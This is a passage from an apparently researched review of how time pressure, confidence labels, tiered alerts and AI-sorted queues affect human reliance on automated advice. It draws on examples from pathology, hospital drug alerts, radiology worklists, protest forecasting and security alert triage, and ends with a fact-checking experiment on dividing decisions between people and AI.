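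weight = |final − first| ÷ (|final − first| + |final − AI|)

If a pathologist's estimate is 40 per cent alone and 50 after seeing the AI's estimate of 60, the weight given to the AI is 0.5. The average weight was 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it, a statistically significant rise. However, a pathologist who ignored the AI but gave a different answer from two weeks before would still score above zero. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), an earlier analysis by the same team, found that participants felt almost equally confident with and without the countdown.

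Giving advice more weight under pressure is not necessarily a mistake. Without the AI, the average error rose from 13.6 percentage points to 15.3 when the countdown was on. If the person's errors and the AI's are independent and neither leans high or low, the best weight for the AI is

H² ÷ (H² + A²)

where H is the typical size of the person's error and A that of the AI's. If 0.48 was the best weight without the countdown, the rise in people's own errors would make 0.54 the best weight with it. That exact match is partly luck, but it shows that a sensible response to hurry could produce a rise of this size.

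People using the AI had an average error of 11.7 points without the countdown and 12.2 with it. The advice reduced error by 1.8 points without the countdown and 3.1 points with it. This fits the optimistic prediction, although the difference between the two reductions was not significant.

Wrong advice may also have done more harm under time pressure. Rosbach and colleagues counted how often it led people to abandon a correct judgement about whether tumour cells made up at least 25 per cent of the sample, a threshold used in DNA testing. This happened in 19 of 280 judgements with the countdown and 19 of 280 without it. The final estimates in these cases were off by an average of 27.8 points with the countdown and 19.4 without it. With so few cases, the difference could easily be chance.

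Rosbach and colleagues point out that pressure in real pathology comes from the number of specimens, not from a countdown on each one. A pathologist working through a queue can finish an easy image quickly and spend the time saved on a harder one.

### Advice before or after a first judgement

The effect of time pressure also depends on when the advice appears. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2024), 316 people prescribed medicines to imaginary aliens by applying written rules to the aliens' symptoms. Everyone had 20 minutes to treat as many aliens as possible. Some saw two timers, one for the whole session and one for a suggested 60 seconds per alien, though they could take longer.

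The AI recommended the best medicine 60 per cent of the time, an acceptable but inferior one 20 per cent of the time and a wrong one the remaining 20 per cent. Choosing the best medicine earned one point, and choosing an acceptable one earned half a point. Some people saw the advice with the puzzle, while others had to answer first and could change their answer after seeing it. The last column of the table is a rough calculation from the average scores and times.

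| Help | Timers | Average score | Seconds per alien | Faulty advice followed | Points in 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 66% | 86 | – | 9 |
| | Yes | 51% | 44 | – | 14 |
| Advice first | No | 77% | 76 | 41% | 12 |
| | Yes | 74% | 41 | 59% | 22 |
| Advice after own answer | No | 79% | 79 | 36% | 12 |
| | Yes | 76% | 55 | 44% | 17 |

Both predictions came true for people who saw the advice first. Without timers, they scored an average of 11 points higher than people without AI, and with timers, 23 points higher. But they also followed significantly more of the faulty advice when the timers were on.

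Asking people to answer before seeing the advice reduced overreliance under time pressure, but they took 14 seconds longer per alien and their average score was nearly the same. Over 20 minutes, hurried people who saw the advice first would earn about five more points than those who answered first, but they would follow about seven faulty recommendations instead of about four. Which arrangement is better depends on how much harm following a faulty recommendation does.

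A designer might ask people to answer before seeing advice only where this helps. In an exploratory analysis, Swaroop and colleagues looked at the half of participants who most often followed faulty advice. On hard timed puzzles, these participants scored 55 per cent when they saw the advice first and 70 per cent when they answered first. The other half gained little from answering first.

In another experiment by Swaroop and colleagues, 159 people worked four five-minute shifts, with timers in alternate shifts. The timers did not significantly increase overreliance, but once people had worked with them, they stayed fast without them. Analysts might similarly keep habits from a busy night when they work a quiet one.

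Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023), in *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, used spatial reasoning and count estimation tasks, and separately limited the time for giving a first answer and the time for considering the AI's suggestion afterwards. The effect of having less time for the first answer depended on the task. When people had less time for the final decision, they were more likely to keep their own answers instead of following the AI. Together with Swaroop's results, this suggests that hurried people tend to keep whichever answer they have first, whether it is the AI's or their own.

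A later face-matching study limited only how long people could look at the faces. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) showed 129 people pairs of faces for two, five or ten seconds. Participants judged whether both pictures showed the same person, saw a simulated AI's verdict and gave a final answer without seeing the faces again. They knew that the AI was right 92.3 per cent of the time.

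The advice raised accuracy from about 63 to 78 per cent after a two-second look, and from about 68 to 80 per cent after ten seconds. The larger gain under pressure again fits the optimistic prediction. People did not accept significantly more of the AI's errors when they had less time, but the AI made only two errors at each time limit, too few for a good test. In every condition, people would have done better by always following the AI, so they lost more accuracy by overruling good advice than by accepting bad advice.

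Time pressure doesn't always make people rely more on automation. In *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, people didn't rely more on an automatic aid when time pressure was high. The aid was right 85 per cent of the time, and people were more accurate without it, so they had little reason to rely on it. Rice and colleagues had earlier found that a highly reliable aid could offset the effects of much stronger time pressure.

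Given these mixed results, we can't simply assume that less time means more reliance. *Offloading Score* (2026) assumes this to test a new measure of reliance on AI. In its experiment, 20 people had one hour for a coding task and another 20 had four hours, and a valid measure should be higher for the one-hour group. Unlike a countdown of a few seconds, a limit on the whole task lets people decide where to spend their time, as analysts with a queue must.

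### Labels and time limits together

Few experiments vary both the label and the time available. *Deciding Fast and Slow* (Rastogi and colleagues, 2020) comes close. The researchers first varied only the time. They asked 47 people to predict whether students would pass a class, and showed them an AI's prediction with each student's details. Some of the AI's correct predictions had been reversed. People rejected 48 per cent of the reversed predictions when they had ten seconds and 67 per cent when they had 25.

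The researchers then recruited 479 people for an experiment that gave some groups 25 seconds when the AI's confidence was low and 10 seconds when it was high. One of these groups also saw the confidence labelled "low" or "high". The AI was right on about half of the low-confidence cases and 70 per cent of the high-confidence ones.

The label helped when the AI's confidence was low and its advice was wrong. In those cases, people with the label got 43.8 per cent right, compared with 37.5 per cent for people with the same time limits but no label. People who worked without AI, with 25 seconds for every case, got 61.8 per cent right, so the label undid only about a quarter of the harm from the bad advice. Across all cases, accuracy was 61.9 per cent with the label and 61.0 per cent without it, not a significant difference.

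This experiment can't show which of the two predictions is right, because "low" always came with a limit of 25 seconds and "high" with a limit of ten. An experiment would have to show each word with both time limits to test whether the label helps people more or less when they are in a hurry.

The best format may also change when people are rushed. *Evaluating the impact of visualization of wildfire hazard upon decision-making under uncertainty* reports three experiments with 180 people, which compared five map designs and a text version. The format made little difference when people had time to consider their decisions. Under time pressure, they did best with a spectrum of colours, even though other maps were more carefully designed. Similarly, a percentage range that readers understand well when they have time may not be the best label for a hurried analyst, though reading a map is a different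 task from checking a report.

Hurried readers might also pay less attention to a second label about the quality of the evidence. In *Time pressure changes how people explore and respond to uncertainty*, 99 people made repeated choices between options with uncertain rewards. Under time pressure, uncertainty influenced their choices less, and they repeated earlier choices more often. An analyst who behaves this way may keep opening familiar kinds of report and ignore a note that a quick check could confirm or refute an unfamiliar report.

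### An experiment that could decide

None of the experiments in this section gave people a set of reports and let them choose which to open. A better test would give three groups of analysts the same 120 reports, with known answers. One group could have an hour, another four hours, and the third eight hours, which is enough to read everything. Within each group, some analysts would see no labels, some would see likelihood words, and others would see likelihood words with percentages.

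The experimenters would also need to vary the order of the reports separately from the labels. If labelled reports always appeared in order of likelihood and unlabelled ones in order of arrival, any benefit might come from the sorting alone. Half of the analysts in each group should therefore receive a sorted queue and the other half an unsorted one.

The labels should be wrong about as often as in a real program, with a few severe true reports placed in the bottom tier. The experimenters would record which reports people opened, for how long and what they concluded. The optimistic prediction is that labels increase the number of true reports found by a larger factor as time gets shorter. The pessimistic prediction is that having less time increases the number of mislabelled true reports missed more among people who see the labels than among people who don't. The group without labels is essential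 because hurried people would miss more reports anyway. If both effects appeared, weighting each missed report by its severity would show whether the labels still helped overall.

By a standard formula, such an experiment would need about 200 people per group to detect a rise from 10 to 20 per cent in the share of analysts who misjudge one particular report. Comparing that rise between time limits would take more people. Rosbach's team had 28 specialists in all. Planting more mislabelled reports in each queue would reduce the number of people needed, but it would also make the labels less accurate than the ones analysts use.

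## Records from hospitals and analysts' queues

Hospital computers log far more decisions than a laboratory experiment can. In *Tiering Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts by Severity Increases Compliance Rates*, Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues (2009) examined 71,350 alerts that two academic hospitals issued between February 2004 and February 2005. Each alert warned a prescriber that a drug they were ordering could interact badly with another of the patient's drugs. Both hospitals used the same checking service, but only one displayed its alerts in tiers by severity.

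The tiers ranked interactions by severity, not by how likely they were to harm a particular patient. The comparison is still relevant to triage because it shows how busy people responded to graded and ungraded alerts in real work.

### Drug alerts with and without tiers

The table shows how often prescribers accepted an alert and changed the patient's medication.

| Alerts | Hospital with tiers | Hospital without tiers |
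|---|---|---|
| Most severe | 100% | 34% |
| Moderately severe | 29% | 10% |
| All | 29% | 10% |

The tiered hospital's computer refused orders with the most severe interactions (a "hard stop"), so the 100 per cent figure is not evidence that prescribers paid attention. *Tiered Inpatient DDI Acceptance Rates*, a slide about the same comparison, labels the two top-tier figures "hard stop" and "not a hard stop".

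The moderately severe alerts are a better test, because prescribers at both hospitals could override them. If the totals cover only these two groups, the hard stop also explains little of the overall difference. The tiered hospital's overall rate was about the same as its rate for moderately severe alerts, so at most one or two alerts in a hundred can have been in the blocked tier.

The slide suggests, however, that prescribers had less alert fatigue because fewer alerts interrupted them, so they may not have been responding to the tiers themselves. A hospital might get the same benefit by cutting interruptions without showing any tiers. Prescribers could also recognise serious interactions to some extent without tiers, accepting the most severe alerts more than three times as often as the moderate ones.

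Comparing two hospitals over the same period can show that they differ but not why, because their doctors, patients and ordering screens may also have differed. If prescribers at the tiered hospital had already accepted 20 per cent of moderate alerts before it introduced tiers, the tiers would account for only nine points of the nineteen-point difference. Records from both hospitals before and after the change could separate the effect of the tiers from that of earlier differences, as long as nothing else changed at only one of them.

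A higher acceptance rate is not always an improvement either. *Drug interaction alerts in older primary care patients* found that only one alert in eleven justified action before the patient's next regular visit. The others were irrelevant to the patient or concerned interactions that doctors were already managing. Those patients were not in hospital, so the proportion may not apply to Paterno's alerts. If the proportion was similar there, many of the extra acceptances would have been unnecessary changes to treatment.

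### Switching off the middle tier

In January 2014, a 400-bed hospital in Baltimore stopped showing alerts for drug interactions of intermediate severity and kept only those for severe ones. *The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (2019) compares the five months before the change with the five months after it. Among orders that raised a single alert, interaction alerts fell from 19,217 to 4,461, and the share that prescribers accepted rose from 2.1 to 3.9 per cent.

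That rise could have happened without anybody changing their behaviour. If prescribers had always accepted 3.9 per cent of severe alerts and 1.5 per cent of intermediate ones, they would have accepted 2.1 per cent of the roughly 4,500 severe and 14,700 intermediate alerts combined. Removing the intermediate alerts would then raise the rate to 3.9 per cent. The hospital could not separate the two tiers in its earlier records, and the researchers acknowledge that a comparison of severe alerts alone might have shown no difference.

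The hospital left the rules for other kinds of alert unchanged, so they provide a fairer test. If fewer interruptions had made prescribers more attentive, they should have accepted more of these alerts too. They accepted 7.7 per cent of duplicate-drug warnings both before and after the change, and their acceptance of allergy warnings fell from 21.4 to 17.9 per cent. A change in the mix of orders with a single alert could have affected these figures slightly, but they show no sign that prescribers paid more attention.

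The design of the alerts may have limited any benefit. Alerts of every type appeared in the same font and colour, and prescribers had to press a "Details" button to see how severe an interaction was. The alerts also appeared only when a prescriber tried to sign off all the orders from a session, when most of the ordering work was already done.

The same arithmetic affects an experiment in a hospital simulator. In *Alarm-Related Workload in Default and Modified Alarm Settings*, Shanmugham, Strawderman and colleagues (2018) gave 30 nurses and nursing assistants either 18 alarms or the 11 that remained after removing seven that needed no action. The first group dealt with 69 per cent of its alarms, or about 12, and the second with 87 per cent, or between nine and ten. Only eight alarms in each set needed action, so both groups may have dealt with all of them. The second group also made fewer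 errors in the alarms it handled, which is better evidence that the shorter list helped.

### Moving urgent scans up the list

Hospitals also use AI programs to pick out scans that may show something urgent. *Should Artificial Intelligence Tell Radiologists Which Study to Read Next?* describes a busy practice that, between 2017 and 2019, introduced a program for detecting bleeding in the brain. The program first showed its findings in a pop-up window on a side screen. Later it marked the suspicious scans in the radiologists' list, and in the last phase the practice used the marks to reorder the list.

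After adjustment for how busy the queue was, reordering the scans changed how long they waited, but neither the pop-up nor the mark alone did. With reordering, marked scans waited an average of 12.0 minutes and unmarked ones 15.5, according to Aidoc, a company that sells such programs. The difference was greatest for scans that doctors had ordered as routine, which would normally have had low priority.

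The radiologists had the information in all three phases, but it made a difference only once the practice used it to set the order of work. This suggests that adding labels to a queue may not help if readers still choose the order themselves. However, the phases came one after another, and the researchers compared them with earlier records. Radiologists may also have trusted the program more by the last phase.

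Other results vary widely. *Artificial Intelligence Across the Radiology Workflow*, a review, cites a deployment in which the median time to detect a brain bleed fell from 512 minutes to 19. Radiology Business' *AI triage system fails to improve radiologist performance or turnaround times* describes a study of nearly 10,000 head scans at the University of Alabama at Birmingham. Radiologists there were less accurate with the AI program, and reports on scans that showed a bleed took longer on average. Part of the variation probably comes from how long scans wait to be read. A program can save hours only where scans would otherwise wait for hours, as the queueing model by Thompson and colleagues also implies.

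Comparing one hospital before and after a change avoids the differences between hospitals, but it can't separate the new program's effect from that of anything else that changed. AuntMinnie's *Using AI to detect brain hemorrhage on CT improves ED workflow* describes one such study, by Seyam and colleagues. After the hospital introduced AI, the time to communicate an acute bleed fell from 73 to 58 minutes. But patients in whom doctors ruled out a bleed also spent less time in the emergency department, down from 205 to 167 minutes during working hours. Reordering alone should have made these patients wait longer, because others were moving ahead of them. The program's negative findings may have helped doctors send them home sooner, or the department may have become faster for other reasons.

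Departments may also buy a program when delays are unusually bad. Some improvement would then be likely even if the program did nothing.

### A randomised trial of reordering

Random assignment deals with most of these problems. Woznitza, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*, analysed 93,326 chest X-rays that primary care doctors requested from five groups of English hospitals. An AI program examined the X-rays every day but moved abnormal ones up the list only on randomly chosen days.

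| Median time from X-ray to | Days without reordering | Days with reordering |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist's report | 47 hours | 34 hours |
| CT scan | 53 days | 53 days |
| Lung cancer diagnosis | 46 days | 44 days |
| Start of cancer treatment | 72.5 days | 76 days |

Only the difference in the first row is statistically significant. Reports came 13 hours sooner, which could have shortened a 46-day wait for a diagnosis by at most about half a day. Woznitza and colleagues think hospitals lacked the capacity to report X-rays immediately and arrange the next tests. In April 2025, the median wait for a chest CT scan was 15 days. In an earlier study by some of the same researchers, radiographers reported X-rays immediately and sent patients for a CT scan the same day. This cut the median time to a lung cancer diagnosis from 63 days to 32.

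The trial's estimate of the effect on CT scans is fairly precise, ranging from 7 per cent less time to 2 per cent more. Its estimate for diagnosis is much rougher, ranging from 17 per cent less time to 16 per cent more, because only 558 people had lung cancer.

Randomising by day also has a weakness. A typical report took nearly two days, so flagged X-rays from a day with reordering could overtake X-rays still waiting from a day without it. The overtaken X-rays would then wait longer, and the 13-hour difference would exaggerate the benefit to patients as a whole.

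The trial also recorded how long people with cancer waited for a diagnosis with and without an AI flag. The table combines both kinds of day.

| AI program | Radiologist's report | People with cancer | Median days to diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | Abnormal | 450 | 38 |
| Normal | Abnormal | 22 | 50 |
| Abnormal | Normal | 53 | 106 |
| Normal | Normal | 33 | 177 |

The program flagged 503 of the 558 cancers, but a flag was of limited use if the radiologist then reported the X-ray as normal. The 53 people this happened to waited about twice as long as the 22 whose cancer only the radiologist noticed. The two groups may also have had different kinds of cancer, since a tumour that is hard to see on an X-ray is probably smaller and causes fewer symptoms.

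The program and the radiologists disagreed on 30 per cent of all X-rays, so following every flag would have created a lot of work. Experts reviewed 26,505 of these disagreements and found nothing that needed action in 81 per cent.

### When half the queue is urgent

Tiers lose much of their value if most reports end up near the top, a problem known as tier inflation. *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times* (Sridharan, Png and colleagues, 2026), a study in Singapore, shows how easily this can happen. Eight radiologists first reported 1,054 chest X-rays in order of arrival. After a four-week break, they reported the same X-rays from a list that an AI program had sorted into four tiers. The table gives the average number of minutes from the start of a reporting session to the finished report.

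| Tier | Share of X-rays | Order of arrival | Sorted list, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 2.7% | 711 | 42 |
| Urgent | 41.9% | 926 | 79 |
| Non-urgent | 16.0% | 897 | 83 |
| Normal | 39.4% | 826 | 88 |

The times fell by about 90 per cent in every tier. Sorting alone cannot achieve this, because moving one X-ray forward moves another back. In the second round, the program also drafted the reports, and the median time to write one fell from two minutes to 32 seconds. The radiologists had also read the X-rays before.

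The differences between tiers are a better measure of the sorting's effect. Critical X-rays clearly came first. Urgent ones were ready only four minutes before non-urgent ones and nine minutes before normal ones, much smaller gaps than if a radiologist had worked straight down a sorted list. The radiologists may not have followed the order, or differences between sessions may have hidden part of the effect.

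A crowded top tier helps readers less, even if they follow the order. In a queue of 100 X-rays, one in the top tier is read 23rd on average if that tier holds 45, and third if it holds five. The Singapore program assigned tiers by type of finding, so any X-ray on which it detected an enlarged heart or a nodule counted as urgent. Radiologists removed at least one of its suggested findings from 47 per cent of the X-rays, so some of the urgent ones probably didn't belong in that tier.

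Suppliers of drug databases also disagree about how many interactions should get the top severity rating. *Screening for Potential Drug–Drug Interactions in Patients Receiving Anticoagulant Therapy* compares databases on the same 130 prescriptions. One database found 766 interactions and rated 343 of them (45 per cent) as "major" and only 22 as "minor". Another found 1,172 but rated just 64 (about 5 per cent) as "major". A hospital that switched from the second database to the first would see more than five times as many "major" alerts for the same patients.

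This doesn't show which database is right, but suppliers have a clear reason to put interactions in the top tiers. A supplier that places a dangerous interaction too low may be blamed for an injury, while placing a harmless one too high causes thousands of small interruptions. Hospitals may also worry about the legal consequences of switching alerts off, as *The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* points out.

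### Whether people neglect the lower tiers

Neglect is harder to detect than inflation because a log can show which alerts people dismissed, but not what they would have found in the ones they never opened.

The hospital records show little sign that staff neglected lower-ranked items when they still had to deal with every item. In Paterno's comparison, prescribers accepted more of the moderate alerts at the hospital with tiers, so the top tier did not obviously draw attention away from them. In the English trial, the slowest quarter of reports took at least 93 hours on days with reordering and 99 hours on days without it, so X-rays at the back of the list do not seem to have waited longer when others moved ahead. Unlike the insurance analyst, who can leave a hundred reports unread, the radiologists had to report every X-ray eventually.

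The Baltimore hospital went further and hid a whole tier of alerts. Its researchers did not measure injuries from drug interactions, and they acknowledge that the change may have removed some important alerts.

Surveys can show only what staff say they do. In *Nurses’ Clinical Alarm–Related Behaviors and Their Associated Factors* (Kamuyalo, Li and colleagues, 2026), 434 critical care nurses in Malawi rated how often they behaved in certain ways, from 1 (never) to 5 (always). They said they usually prioritized simultaneous alarms by alarm level (average 4.4). They also said they responded to all alarms in their area (4.3) and responded immediately (4.5), though nobody can respond immediately to several alarms at once.

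The nurses were less consistent about alarms they believed to be false. When asked whether they ignored or silenced such alarms, they answered near the middle of the scale on average, as expected from the cry-wolf effect. After adjusting for other differences, more experienced nurses reported slightly worse habits, perhaps because they had grown used to the alarms or were more candid.

### Analysts who choose their own cut-off

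Intelligence analysts used a different kind of graded queue in EMBERS, a system that began forecasting protests and other civil unrest in Latin America in 2012. It drew on news, social media, food prices and other public data (Muthiah, Butler and colleagues, 2016, *EMBERS at 4 years*). Each forecast gave a date, a city, the type of protest and the section of the population that would take part. An outside organisation catalogued real events from newspapers, and each forecast that matched an event earned up to one point for each of the four details.

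The system also predicted how many of the four points a forecast would earn. Analysts could use this expected quality score to adjust how many forecasts they received. The score is not a simple likelihood, because a score of 3 could mean either that the system was certain to get three details right and the fourth wrong, or that it had a three-in-four chance of getting everything right and would otherwise score nothing.

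Analysts used the system in two ways. Some set it to catch as many events as possible, then applied their usual methods to find the forecasts that interested them. Others wanted only the most reliable forecasts, often because they were studying one country or testing a theory, such as whether disruption in the oil market leads to unrest.

The system's published results give an idea of what is at stake in that choice. The last two columns follow from the first two.

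| Time since start | Share of events forecast | Share of forecasts that matched an event | Misses per 100 events | False alarms per 100 events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 80% | 59% | 20 | 56 |
| 24 months | 65% | 94% | 35 | 4 |
| 36 months | 79% | 87% | 21 | 12 |

In its second year, the system eliminated most of its false alarms but missed more events. By the third year, it caught nearly as many events as in the first, with far fewer false alarms, so the developers must also have improved the forecasts themselves.

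An adjustable cut-off suits readers whose available time varies, but the evidence that analysts benefited from it is weak. That evidence comes from the developers' conversations with users. The developers did not record how many analysts used each approach, which forecasts they opened or what they missed.

The developers also had the system write a short summary of each forecast. One summary predicted a violent protest in Caracas on 18 February 2014. It included the names of the people involved, the reasons for the protest, and the number of similar warnings the system had recently issued. It also included a statistical significance value to 14 decimal places, which would not help an analyst in a hurry.

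### How security staff treat low-confidence reports

Organisations that defend computer networks warn each other about new attacks, but they can't act on every warning they receive. Kantor, Egan and colleagues (2017), in *Confidence Assertions in Cyber-Security for an Information-Sharing Environment*, interviewed eight experts about how they judge such warnings and spoke less formally with four more. They also asked a panel of four to assess a list of possible practices.

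The panel disagreed about whether to send a "low confidence" report whenever a device seems to have been hacked. All four thought it was feasible and two had done it, but only one considered it important and two unimportant. One panelist stressed the value of an early warning. Another comment was that such a report must make clear that the recipient needs to check it.

Staff relied more on where a warning came from. All four panellists thought it important to act first on reports from organisations on a trusted list. Staff also became more confident when several sources reported the same threat or they saw signs of it on their own monitoring screens. One system administrator described a state centre that asked recipients to search their own logs, because a match would make the centre more confident in its warning.

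Formal labels were hardly an alternative, because there was no standard way to express confidence. The same administrator found no field for confidence in an automated feed of threat reports. Where labels did exist, people were unsure how to respond. A state official said partners asked whether a "high" threat level meant they should act at once or look for the threat and report back.

Kantor and colleagues also found no clear rule for combining labels. Suppose two organisations both report the same threat with medium confidence. The label doesn't show whether each organisation first suspected a serious attack and then found little evidence, or first saw no threat and then became suspicious. In the first case the two reports together are reassuring, and in the second they are more worrying than either one alone.

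These are the opinions of about a dozen people and a panel of four, not records of what staff did with real warnings. They also date from before language models wrote security reports. More recently, Okada, Oba and Yanai (2026) asked 15 people from eight organisations what makes a good report on a security alert, in *LLMs, You Can Evaluate It!*. The resulting criteria include a clear conclusion, specific next steps in order of priority, and explicit assumptions. The interviews did not test confidence labels, but specific next steps would spare readers from asking what a "high" threat level means.

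### Simulated analysts

*Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, from January 2026, reports that a better display of confidence can prevent thousands of missed attacks. No analysts took part in the tests. The researchers ran two detection programs on a standard set of recorded network traffic and used fixed rules in place of people viewing three different displays.

When no score was shown, the simulated analyst escalated alerts that the program rated at least 50 per cent likely to be attacks. The threshold was 70 per cent with an uncalibrated score and 9 per cent with a calibrated score and a recommendation. The 9 per cent threshold follows from the researchers' assumption that a missed attack was ten times as bad as a false alarm.

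| Detection program | Threshold | Missed attacks | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 50% | 23,693 | 12,959 |
| | 70% | 32,490 | 9,285 |
| | 9%, calibrated | 2,286 | 20,396 |
| Random forest | 50% | 27,400 | 12,034 |
| | 70% | 27,509 | 7,681 |
| | 9%, calibrated | 77 | 18,007 |

Most of the improvement comes from the lower threshold. With logistic regression, the third rule passes on nearly 29,000 more alerts than the first, and the simulation puts no limit on how many alerts people can investigate. The harm from the second display is also assumed, because the researchers chose the 70 per cent rule themselves. With random forest, that rule cost slightly less overall than the first.

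The third display has a safety feature that passes on "highly uncertain" alerts even if they fall below the 9 per cent threshold. The feature never changes a decision in this test, because the researchers define these alerts as having a calibrated score between 45 and 55 per cent, far above the threshold.

The researchers postponed the human study because they had limited resources and needed ethics approval. It would show people the same alerts with each of the three displays and record what they decided and how long they took. It would also test whether real analysts follow a recommendation to pass on an alert that is 90 per cent likely to be harmless. People in the road-salting game often ignored similar advice.

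## Studies of ranking, withholding and automatic closing

The strongest argument against relying on labels is that a program that computes a probability for every report could apply a threshold itself, without asking a hurried person to interpret a label. A label helps only if the reader notices it, understands it and acts on it, and people often fail at one of these steps. For example, many readers never opened the tables that define likelihood words, and marking suspicious scans did not change waiting times until the radiology practice reordered its list.

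More human review can also lead a team to miss more attacks. *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (2026) models a hypothetical security team whose analysts judge alerts with 90 per cent accuracy. If they have time to review every alert instead of 12 per cent of them, the false alarm rate falls from 12.6 to 0.7 per cent. But the share of attacks detected also falls, from 97.1 to 88.5 per cent, because the analysts dismiss some real attacks.

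### Four ways to act on a score

A program can sort the reports without showing labels, or it can hide reports below a threshold. It can act on the most likely reports without waiting for a person, for example by locking an account. Or it can act on the most likely reports, close the least likely, and send people only the uncertain ones.

The table applies these arrangements to the insurance analyst's hour with 120 reports, 12 of them true. It assumes that the analyst recognises every true report they read.

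| Arrangement | Reports read | True reports acted on | Wrongful actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorted list without labels | 15 | 8.5 | 0 |
| "Almost no chance" tier hidden, rest unsorted | 15 | 7.5 | 0 |
| Automatic action on "likely" tier, rest unsorted | 15 | 7.7 | 3 |
| Both ends automatic, "unlikely" tier to analyst | 10 | 10 | 3 |

The sorted list does as well as labels that the analyst follows perfectly. The last arrangement catches the most true reports, leaves 20 minutes to spare and ensures that the analyst reads the payroll report. However, the program closes two true reports and acts on three false ones, perhaps locking out employees who did nothing wrong.

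### Ranking and hiding reports

The usefulness of a ranked list depends heavily on how its scores are calculated. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, simulated the network of a large technology company under attack. A team that opened only the ten highest-ranked case files each day found 46 per cent of attacks when the scoring also passed suspicion between linked accounts, devices and services, and 21 per cent when it did not. The simulated team followed the order exactly, which real analysts may not do. Ranking by likelihood alone would put the payroll report too low, so the program should also consider severity and reading time.

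Some security companies already hide or close alerts on a large scale. Turcotte, Labrèche and Paquette (2025), in *Automated Alert Classification and Triage (AACT)*, report that their system cut the number of alerts shown to analysts by 61 per cent over six months, with a false negative rate of 1.36 per cent. *Carbon Filter* (2024) describes a system that removes 82 per cent of false alerts and misclassifies at most 0.1 per cent of malicious ones. In both cases, the developers evaluated their own system. If 1.36 per cent is the share of malicious alerts that the first system closes, it would close 136 a year at a centre that receives 10,000.

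Hiding unlikely reports makes the most sense when every alert interrupts someone. In the Berlin experiments, the stricter alarm did not sound for doubtful containers, and people who used it missed fewer faults than people with graded displays. Hiding also saves the time that cautious readers spend on unlikely reports. But it adds little in a sorted queue, because the analyst runs out of time before reaching the bottom tier.

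### Hiding doubtful verdicts

A program can also show a case but hide its verdict when the verdict is doubtful. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*. In their study, 259 clinicians read lightly altered records of real hospital patients with breathing difficulties and chose treatments. An AI estimated the likelihood of three possible causes, each with its own treatment. One group saw all the estimates. The other group saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of the wrong estimates and a few correct ones.

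The table covers only the decisions for which the AI was wrong or would have withheld its estimate.

| | No AI | Estimates shown | Estimates hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments not given | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Needless treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Hiding the estimates eliminated nearly all of the extra needless treatments, but clinicians still missed just as many needed ones. They had confirmed beforehand that a hidden estimate could mean the condition was either present or absent, but they may still have taken a missing estimate as a sign that nothing was wrong, or concentrated on the causes for which they saw one. Analysts might likewise neglect an unlabeled report in a queue where most reports have labels.

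Jabbour and colleagues used the patients' true diagnoses to choose which estimates to hide. A program in actual use would have to predict which of its estimates were wrong, so hiding estimates would probably work less well.

### Finding the best mix of people and automation

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) presents a method for choosing between such arrangements without testing each one. The method requires data on how accurately people judge claims when they see the AI's probability for every claim.

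The designer first calibrates the AI's probabilities. People then judge claims while seeing these probabilities. Their answers give an estimate of V(x), the share of claims they judge correctly when the AI's probability is x.

The next step is to compare V(x) with the accuracy of the AI alone. If the AI calls a claim true whenever x is above one half, and false otherwise, it is right with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. The best accuracy available at each probability is therefore

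W(x) = max{V(x), x, 1 − x}

Where V(x) is the largest of the three, a person should decide. Otherwise, the AI should.

The designer must also choose how much detail to show people. Let V(p) be the share of claims people judge correctly when shown a probability p. Suppose the AI gives half of the claims a 40 per cent chance of being true and the other half 60 per cent. People who see only the average, 50 per cent, judge V(0.5) of the claims correctly, while people who see the exact figures judge the average of V(0.4) and V(0.6) correctly. If V is convex, meaning its graph curves upward like a U, showing the exact figures is never worse than showing an average. If V has a hump, perhaps because people stop making an effort when the AI seems sure, hiding some detail can be better.

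The designer can now predict the accuracy of any arrangement by averaging over all claims, using V for the claims people decide and the AI's own accuracy for the rest. A better AI gives extreme probabilities more often, which changes the average but not V, so the designer doesn't have to repeat the experiment.

The method assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they receive, not on how a label expresses it. This assumption is doubtful for words such as "unlikely", which can sound like advice. Agarwal and colleagues avoided this problem by showing only percentages.

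### The fact-checking experiment

In July 2024, 1,501 Americans each judged 30 statements drawn from Wikipedia, about two thirds of them true. For each statement, they saw a calibrated probability from OpenAI's GPT-4o that it was true. They could search the web and earned a bonus for each correct answer. When the AI's probability was between 33 and 69 per cent, people did better than the AI alone. At 50 per cent, for example, they were right 62 per cent of the time. Outside that range, they would have done better by following the AI. People's accuracy, plotted against the AI's probability, formed an upward-curving line. Under the study's method, this meant the best policy was to show people the exact probability for every statement they had to decide.

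In September, the researchers tested five arrangements on 2,000 other people. The last column of the table shows the average time people spent per statement, counting the statements the AI decided alone.

| Who decides | What people see | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy | Seconds per statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Overall share of true statements | 67.3% | 68.9% | 48 |
| People | One of three percentages | 73.2% | 72.5% | 45 |
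| People | Exact percentage | 73.5% | 72.3% | 45 |
| AI if confident, otherwise people | Share true among the rest | 74.8% | 74.7% | 16 |
| AI if confident, otherwise people | Exact percentage | 75.1% | 74.9% | 20 |

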